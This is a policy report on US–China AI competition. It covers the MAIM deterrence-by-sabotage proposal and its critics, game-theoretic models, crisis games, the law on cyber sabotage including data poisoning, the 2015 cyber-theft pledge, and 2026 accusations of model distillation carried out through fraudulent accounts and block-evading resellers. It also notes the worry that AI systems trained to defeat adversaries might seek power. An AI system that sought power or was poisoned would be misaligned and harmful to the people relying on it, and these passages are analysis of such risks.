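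The United States and its European allies say the attacks do not excuse Iran, and they accuse it of "stonewalling". Grossi says no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. Iran had also restricted monitoring and failed to explain the uranium traces well before June 2025. But Iran has some reason to fear inspection. It told IAEA members in November that the United States would inevitably learn what inspectors found and could use it to plan further attacks.

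This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, and the attacks have made it worse for both sides. Other governments now need much more intrusive inspection than before June 2025, because they must first find the missing uranium. Iran has more reason to refuse, because its enemies would learn from the same inspection where the uranium is. Araghchi says the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting its seven demands or by taking smaller confidence-building steps first. Those smaller steps could serve as the costly signals that Kydd recommends, but they would not help inspectors find the uranium.

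## The proposal to deter AI rivals by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects, and argue that the threat would stabilise the race. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The threats would be made openly, whereas Israel never officially claimed most of its sabotage in Iran. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

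Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had it, that country might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. They therefore expect states to disable any project that seems close to giving a rival dominance. States that foresee this should give up seeking dominance.

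The threatened actions escalate from covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks and, only as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say this can stabilise the rivalry "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because states only have to recognise the position they are already in.

MAIM relies on stopping an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, make the escalation ladder clear in advance and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look drastically escalatory. A minimal version needs no treaty, but they think a more stable one would include verification and enforcement.

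### The chance of a standoff

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. Delaney assigns each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
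|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | China would still have nuclear weapons |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China would not trust the United States to leave its government in place | China would fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
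| The United States then backs down | 60% | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move its AI work to protected sites |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each probability raises it to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%.

Delaney's figures also imply a 42% chance that China carries out effective sabotage, including a 17% chance that it does so and the United States does not back down. So for every three cases in which sabotage leads to restraint, there are two in which the United States keeps racing or fights back. This ratio is rough, because the United States might also hold back in response to threats alone, but it shows how much of the danger lies in cases where the sabotage works.

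### Deciding when to attack

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr has since restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that superintelligence is likely to arrive through many small advances, so there is no obvious moment at which a rival should attack. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each government would therefore watch the other with near-paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

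Others make similar objections. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts AI progress with a nuclear attack, which crosses a clear line. *Refining MAIM*, from Nate Soares's institute, MIRI, argues that stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that the current form of MAIM does not meet these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how little rivals can see of each other's work.

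Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do draw a red line, at AI systems that do AI research fully autonomously rather than help human researchers. They cite projections that such a system would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that if talks fail to make the limits clear, states can communicate them through early and limited sabotage.

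The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone would notice if it failed, whereas the automation of research is gradual and happens inside a company. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service might steal better evidence, and Delaney expects American labs to be too insecure to prevent it. But the service would still have to judge how much of the research AI was doing alone, and its government would have to decide whether that justified an attack.

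Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, since a frightened government might attack whether or not it had announced such a policy. Their proposal might reduce the danger if it led rivals to discuss their fears earlier. But it could also increase the danger, because a government that has publicly threatened to act may find it harder to wait when the evidence is unclear.

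### Whether the threat is credible, and for how long

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be easier than that, because frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres that are hard to put underground, and most labs have poor security. They add that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

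Even a credible threat might not deter a rival. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful without stopping the race. Protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time away from research, and a rival could target the most dangerous methods first to encourage safer ones. Slowing the race and making it safer is a more modest aim than preventing any bid for dominance.

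*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI progress but not halt it permanently, because better chips, better algorithms and training across many sites would eventually leave attackers without a large target. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM would be temporary, but hope it can hold for some years, until states have something easier to verify.

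The danger could grow over those years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI labs learned to defend themselves against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone. A government that wrongly believed a data centre held its rival's most advanced project might then risk nuclear war to destroy it. The two also worry that countries under such pressure would train AI systems to defeat an adversary, which might encourage the systems to seek power. But a slower race would leave more time to work out how to make AI safe. They cannot say which effect would be larger, and they do not reject deterrence outright, although they prefer cooperation.

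### From a standoff to verification

Delaney and the defenders of MAIM both think the threat of sabotage could lead to an agreement. Even if each country could stop the other from racing ahead, each would still fear that the other would build superintelligence in secret, so Delaney argues that both would benefit from developing reliable verification. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that maintaining deterrence would give them one. The ability to sabotage would also help enforce an agreement, because a country caught cheating would know that its rivals could stop it.

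The trust model suggests this could work if both countries have already agreed that fully autonomous AI research will provoke sabotage. Almost any rival would respond if the other country then started such research, so the sabotage, like ordinary spying, would barely lower trust. Without an agreed line, the victim might suspect that the attacker just wanted to win the race, and trust could fall as sharply as after a secretly broken promise. The lack of an agreed threshold therefore matters for later cooperation as well as for deterrence.

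The threat could also make verification harder to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Under MAIM, a list of where a country keeps its chips would also be a list of targets. Iran complained that nuclear inspections created the same risk. A country under threat might therefore hide its data centres, which would leave its rival with less evidence of compliance.

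The comparison with Iran is therefore awkward for MAIM's supporters. Covert sabotage such as Stuxnet did not prevent the 2015 agreement, but the open strikes, which were closer to the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, did most to shut inspectors out. However, Iran could not do comparable damage to the American programme. Two equally vulnerable AI powers might have more reason to compromise, though no pair of states has yet tested this.

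Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want labs to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their progress and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This weaker security would make the models easier to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop dangerous AI from spreading to terrorists, so they would need security that stops criminals from stealing models but still lets foreign governments disrupt the labs.

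### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

Philip Root (2026), also writing for RAND, models the race as a game between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The two countries would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone.

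Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing cheats. But a race to AGI may end once someone wins, as in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which would weaken the threat of later punishment.

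The prospects improve when Root includes risks that both countries share and that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could give the two countries room to cooperate on preventing that spread.

A shared danger can change the choice in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the payoffs are the same except that sabotage by either country leads both to hide their work and neglect safety, which lowers each country's payoff by d.

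| What happens | One country's payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 2 |
| Only this country sabotages | 3 − d |
| Both sabotage | 1 − d |
| Only the rival sabotages | 0 − d |

When d is below 1, each country prefers sabotage regardless of what its rival does. When d is above 1, it prefers restraint if it puts the chance that its rival will also show restraint above 1/d, which is two-thirds when d is 1.5 and one-third when d is 3. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium in both cases, so a greater danger makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

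The example assumes that sabotage makes AI development more dangerous. Supporters of MAIM expect it to make development safer by delaying a reckless project. If they are right, a government that became more worried about AI would have more reason to attack. Whether fear of AI leads to cooperation or sabotage therefore depends partly on how the victim responds. Iran responded to the April 2021 attack on Natanz by enriching uranium to a higher level, which is some evidence that a victim may speed up its work.

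### How players behave in AI crisis games

Researchers have also studied these decisions with human players in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The companies usually end up racing, and often tell governments that safety is a priority while neglecting it internally. The game's facilitators also found that chip supply disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

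*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a foreign AGI programme or breakthrough. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response did not necessarily mean sabotage.

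Such games can show how people reason under pressure, and the finding that military action sometimes occurs in them is a warning that it could happen in reality. But they cannot be used to forecast how often a real government would attack. The designers decide how powerful AI becomes and which moves the players can make, and nobody dies if a player makes a mistake. A game must also finish in a day or so, while a real leader would hear from generals and diplomats over weeks or months.

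Other research, like the games, has found that beliefs are important. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examined what might tempt a state to use force to keep a rival from gaining AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study found that the risk of such an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to get it.

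This is a problem for MAIM, which cannot deter anyone who does not share those beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that for MAIM to work, governments must already believe their rivals see superintelligence as decisive or extremely dangerous. Accordingly, one step Delaney lists for supporters of MAIM is to make China more worried about the race. If the RAND study is right, this could both strengthen deterrence and make an attack more likely.

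### The law on cyber sabotage

International law restricts the more severe steps on MAIM's escalation ladder much more than the milder ones. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses to develop AI. One method is data poisoning, or corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong things. A lab that gave altered answers to customers it suspected of copying its model would be doing something similar, although these rules apply to states.

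The UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. The exceptions are consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning and most other cyber sabotage would not count as force. Many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has formally called it one.

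Sabotage below that level can still break the rule against intervention in another state's affairs. An intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive and concerns matters that the state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that whether data poisoning is coercive depends on the intended outcome. It may be coercive if the United States wants to dictate China's actions, but a carefully limited operation might only impede Chinese progress and break no rule. They conclude that international law does not forbid cyber sabotage as such, much as it does not forbid spying, but stress that they are not recommending it.

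On this analysis, MAIM might be harder to justify than unannounced sabotage, because it aims to make a rival abandon a policy. A threat to bomb data centres would raise a more serious problem, since the Charter prohibits threats as well as attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack or an imminent one. But they were writing about AI research in general, and a government that believed a rival was weeks away from disarming it would probably argue that its case was different.

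The law is also less settled than Corn and Jensen's conclusion may suggest. They acknowledge that the limits of the rule on intervention are vague and that states have done little to clarify how it applies to cyber operations. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that violates another country's sovereignty is unlawful in itself. If it is, the law permits much less sabotage than Corn and Jensen think.

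### A promise not to attack

Existing law may allow cyber sabotage, so a specific promise to refrain from it could add a restraint. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two governments could then build on the commitment by cooperating against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

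Mazarr admits that promises alone are not enough, because China and the United States trust each other too little. An untrustworthy government could make the same promise and still prepare an attack, so the promise would be a weak signal in Kydd's sense. The rest of the plan is therefore meant to make an attack less useful and less tempting. Each country would gather better intelligence on the other's AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and wider society from AI-related threats. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium" and regards protection as its most important part.

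In the trust model, protection reduces the trust a country needs to cooperate, much as verification does, because a country that can survive a broken promise loses less by keeping its own. Mazarr argues that protection is closer to Cold War nuclear deterrence, in which each side was deterred because it could not destroy the other's ability to retaliate. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to strike first.

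In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour protecting AI infrastructure, along with developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to keep its options open and avoid disaster however the technology develops. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or restrict its pace.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no government faces sudden defeat. Mazarr says that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect sudden defeat, but accepts that this could change. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes the assumption of gradual progress less safe, although a doubling in one company's pace is still far from a sudden jump to military dominance. If leaders came to expect such a jump, they would be under strong pressure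 to break a promise not to attack.

Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure. This would protect them from attack but make a limit on training much harder to verify, which could obstruct later agreements. Stronger defences and spare equipment at known sites would avoid that problem. Hendrycks and Khoja might still object, because a rival that fortifies its data centres becomes harder to stop, and if it also refused to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation of hostile intent.

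## The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft

The United States and China have already tried a bare promise of the kind Mazarr proposes, though theirs covered theft, not attack. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. Detected Chinese intrusions into company networks had already been falling for more than a year, and they stayed low for about two more years. By the end of 2018, American officials were publicly saying that China had broken the agreement.

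### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of theft from foreign companies to a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Obama planned to confront Xi about hacking at a summit that June. Days before the summit, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, that showed how widely American agencies spied. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the leaks weakened whatever leverage the United States had.

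In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five PLA officers with hacking American nuclear, steel and solar companies. These were its first charges against foreign government personnel over commercial hacking. Prosecutors said one officer copied pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. China denied the charges and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the officers has stood trial.

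In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of hackers and of companies that profited from stolen trade secrets. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that sanctions on Chinese companies were nearly ready, weeks before Xi's planned state visit. Meng Jianzhu, a senior Chinese security official, flew to Washington for several days of talks. On 16 September Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records. The two presidents announced the pledge nine days later, and Obama never imposed the sanctions.

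The indictments therefore closed one channel for talks but did not prevent an agreement sixteen months later. They may have helped produce it, because they made the threat of sanctions more believable.

### What the pledge covered

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". An act broke the pledge only if a government carried it out or knowingly supported it, the thieves took business secrets through a network, and the purpose was commercial.

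| Act | Covered by the pledge? |
|---|---|
| Military hackers copy a manufacturer's designs for a state-owned competitor | Yes |
| The same hackers copy fighter aircraft designs for the air force | No |
| Spies steal a government's personnel files | No |
| Spies read a company's emails to prepare their own trade negotiators | Probably not |
| Criminals steal trade secrets without their government's knowledge | No |
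| An employee walks out with the files on a memory stick | No |

The governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime. They set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. The ministers would review how quickly and how well each side answered those requests, but nobody had the job of checking whether either government was still stealing.

Obama acknowledged the gap at the news conference that day, saying, "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He added that he could still use sanctions. He also said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Xi's caveat was reasonable, but it also showed how easily a government could blame a theft on someone else.

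### Two kinds of spying

The United States wanted to ban commercial cyber theft without giving up its own espionage, which included spying on foreign companies. In 2014 newspapers reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. But a presidential directive from January that year allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only for national security, not to give American companies an advantage. Through the pledge, the United States asked China to adopt a rule that American agencies already had.

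American officials applied the distinction even when the United States was the victim. In 2015 they discovered that hackers, whom they believed to be Chinese, had taken the records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handled security clearances. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said American spies would not have hesitated to do the same.

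The distinction between commercial theft and spying for national security also suited the United States, whose companies had more secrets worth stealing than China's. It is harder to apply in China, where the state owns many of the largest companies and a gain for one of them is in some sense a gain for the government. In April 2014 Xi set out a national security doctrine with economic security as its foundation. On that view, helping a Chinese manufacturer catch up with a foreign rival is security work. After Snowden's disclosures, Chinese commentators also had reason to regard the American distinction as self-serving. The state-run *Global Times* wrote of American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

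At the news conference Xi said, through an interpreter, that neither government would engage in "online theft of intellectual properties", and left out the words about commercial advantage. He was probably summarising, though read literally his promise was wider than Obama's, since it would also cover stolen weapons designs. China accepted the full distinction between theft for commercial advantage and other spying in a similar agreement with Britain that October and in a statement by the G20 group of large economies in November, so Beijing certainly understood it. It is less clear whether Chinese officials thought it legitimate.

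Many technologies have both commercial and military uses. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which can guide a missile or a delivery van. The weights of a frontier model would be at least as hard to classify as one or the other.

### The fall in detected intrusions

In June 2016, FireEye published the best-known evidence on compliance. It had followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and counted 262 networks they had broken into since early 2013. Of these, 182 belonged to American organisations, and the rest were in 25 other countries.

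Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye was tracking 60 to 70 active groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw only 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

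FireEye itself was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought the Chinese government might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment. FireEye called the pledge "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

The figures also measure something different from what the pledge banned. FireEye could see that someone had entered a customer's network, could often link the intruder to a known group from the tools, working hours and language settings, and could sometimes see files leaving. It could not see who had ordered the operation or who received the files, and the pledge depended on both. It saw only its own customers and the investigations it was hired for, so its view varied by region. Its monthly chart counts intrusions in progress, so part of the fall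 may reflect victims removing intruders who were already in their networks.

The same limits make it hard to prove a breach of the pledge. FireEye described ten sets of intrusions into companies after mid-2015, but did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of them. In one, a group had copied and compressed files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to remove them. Another group returned in early 2016 to a software company it had first entered in 2012, looked at files on a navigation project and took nothing that FireEye could detect. Three groups broke into four companies in the semiconductor business. These intrusions could have been the early stages of commercial theft or ordinary military espionage.

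CrowdStrike, a competitor, had already reached a harsher verdict in October 2015, when it said it had stopped Chinese intrusions at seven technology or pharmaceutical companies, the first on the day after the pledge. It argued that such targets made sense only for commercial theft. But it had blocked the intruders before they took anything, so it was inferring their purpose from the companies they targeted.

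### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye offered several explanations besides the pledge. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces, and fewer units were running their own hacking operations. An anti-corruption campaign was punishing officials who used state resources for private profit, possibly including soldiers who hacked for paying companies. Public reports had exposed many hacking groups' methods. The United States had also begun to indict people and threaten sanctions.

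The decline began within weeks of the May 2014 indictments, so the timing fits two of these explanations, American pressure and the anti-corruption campaign, which was well under way by then. The main military reorganisation fits less well as the original cause because Xi created the new force in charge of cyber operations only on 31 December 2015, although preparations may have disrupted the hackers' work earlier.

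The figures could also have fallen because groups hid their activity better. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones could evade detection. But FireEye found no coordinated change in methods, and one group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. However, the data would not include the groups that hid best.

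American intelligence agencies accepted that the decline was real, and in their public threat assessments of 2017 and 2018 they put detected Chinese cyber activity well below its level before the pledge. In 2018 they added that most operations against American industry targeted defence contractors and technology firms that serve governments and businesses worldwide. That looks like a shift towards targets the pledge allowed, though hackers could also use the technology firms to reach their customers' trade secrets.

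### The accusations of breach

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou. One had allegedly stolen files in January 2016 from the navigation company Trimble, which was working on a product to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. If the charge is true, this was commercial theft within four months of the pledge. Private researchers had linked the security company to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

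In December 2018 prosecutors went further, accusing two men of working with a branch of the ministry to break into companies that run other firms' computer systems, and through them into clients in at least twelve countries. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this violated China's commitment, and several allied governments also criticised China. A month earlier Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, had said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year. China denied the accusations.

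An October 2018 indictment accused Chinese intelligence officers of stealing aircraft engine designs, but the hacking it described ended in May 2015, before the pledge, so it is not evidence of a breach. Together, though, the allegations make it likely that commercial theft fell for a time and then recovered, with civilian intelligence officers and their contractors doing more of it and the army less. Trade relations were also collapsing in 2018, which may have removed any reason Beijing still had for restraint.

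### The voluntary norms at the United Nations

In July 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack its computer emergency response teams. They also should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. None of the norms deals with commercial espionage. Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report in the same document as their own pledge.

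In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A new UN group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. Governments reaffirmed the UN cyber norms in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent UN forum to continue the work from 2026. The norms are still voluntary, and no UN body rules on breaches.

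These norms have had some effect, according to Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues (2022) in *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, a RAND report. They found that no major cyber power had launched widespread destructive attacks on another, and that all of them still endorsed the rule on critical infrastructure. This is weak evidence, since fear of retaliation would produce the same restraint. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had entered energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, which China denies. It is unclear whether the norm covers access that has not yet caused damage, a grey area similar to the one in the pledge.

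Mazarr and colleagues found that successful norms tend to be simple and to concern harm to innocent people. The rule on power grids meets this test much better than a rule that depends on why someone copied a file. They suggested prioritizing infrastructure, elections and the core systems of the internet, and did not list commercial theft.

### How the promise lost its value

A pledge that nobody can check loses credibility faster than good behaviour can restore it. Suppose a government would find a suspicious intrusion in 30% of years if its rival were cheating, and in 10% of years if the rival were keeping the pledge, because it sometimes mistakes ordinary spying for commercial theft. If it starts out 70% confident that the rival is keeping the pledge, one discovery lowers its confidence to 44%. It would then need five quiet years to get back above 70%, because cheating would usually go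 unnoticed in any given year. If inspectors could catch a cheat in 90% of years, a discovery would lower the government's confidence further, but a single quiet year would restore it.

The arrangements around the pledge weakened as well. The ministerial dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a new one, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. The threat of sanctions, which had helped to bring about the pledge, was no longer immediate, and China had not committed in writing to explain intrusions it denied.

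In March 2018 Donald Trump ordered tariffs on Chinese goods, citing four findings, one of which was cyber theft. In the memorandum (Federal Register, 2018), he complained that the stolen information serves China's "military modernization, and economic development". He thus combined military and commercial spying, which the United States had treated separately in 2015, into one complaint. The other findings concerned investment and licensing rules, so Trump would probably have imposed tariffs even if China had kept the pledge.

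American negotiators kept accepting Chinese promises, but they wanted a way to enforce them. The January 2020 trade agreement required China to treat electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft, and it let either country retaliate if talks about a complaint failed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi issued a statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification, but it did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want.

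Disappointment over technology theft has lasted. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) recalls the optimism of 2015 and reports hearing "less optimism about any ideological restraint" now. Lohn says the hoped-for restraint "may or may not have included" thefts like the one from OPM. The pledge's text plainly did not cover them, so some of the disappointment concerns a promise China never made. Lohn's recommendations, none of which relies on a new Chinese commitment, include stronger security at AI companies, clearer laws against copying models and better tracking of chips.

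## Copying models by distillation and the 2026 US–China talks

In 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale while it was arranging talks with Beijing on AI safety. The accusations began as company complaints in February and led three American agencies to issue a joint advisory on 8 September. Within two weeks, the two governments held their first official AI talks since May 2024.

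The alleged copying was distillation. A copier sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the stronger model shows its step-by-step reasoning, the copier can train on that too. The copier can also have the stronger model grade the copier's model's attempts and use the grades in training. The copier therefore needs less research and computing power than the original developer did.

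### The accusations

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises what three American developers disclosed in February about the copying. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had disguised their requests by sending them through third parties. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

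The developers had good evidence for part of this. They can see which accounts send requests, how many each account sends and what the requests are about. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing the copying with unrelated requests. But a developer has to infer which company is behind a reseller and cannot see what that company does with the answers. Just Security's article argues for sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved the copier's model.

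The White House made its own accusation in April through its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios. In July, American officials claimed more specifically that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by warning of sanctions, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

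The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published the September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also allegedly used "transfer stations", which are grey-market resellers that hide a customer's location, and software that switched routes whenever the model's developer blocked one.

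The agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the copying. Awareness without support would not have broken the 2015 pledge. In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the models and skills that the companies copied, but did not explain how they traced the requests to the companies. The agencies may have had secret sources to protect, but readers outside the American government had to take much of the accusation on trust.

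### Models that came out too late

Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out, and a company cannot normally copy a model's answers before the developer releases the model.

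| American models on the DeepSeek list | Release | Available by mid-2025? | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Borderline | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

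The most likely explanation is that the agencies counted later versions under the same names. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If so, the agencies ended the period too early, but DeepSeek could still have done the copying.

The dates weaken another of the agencies' claims more. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and only a few older OpenAI models on the list were available when DeepSeek trained it. The agencies may be right about the cost, but most of the models they list came out too late to support the claim.

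The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about three weeks after M2, the MiniMax model that supposedly benefited. MiniMax updated M2 in December 2025, so the agencies may again have meant a later version.

None of this shows that the accusation is false, and Anthropic's account data independently supports part of it. But the agencies wanted to persuade companies and allied governments as well as warn them. Errors that anyone can find by checking release dates make persuasion harder and make it easier for Beijing to dismiss the rest of the accusation.

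### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

China rejected the accusation the day after the advisory appeared. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". Mao attributed China's progress to its own technological strength and called for more cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism" in response to the July sanctions threat.

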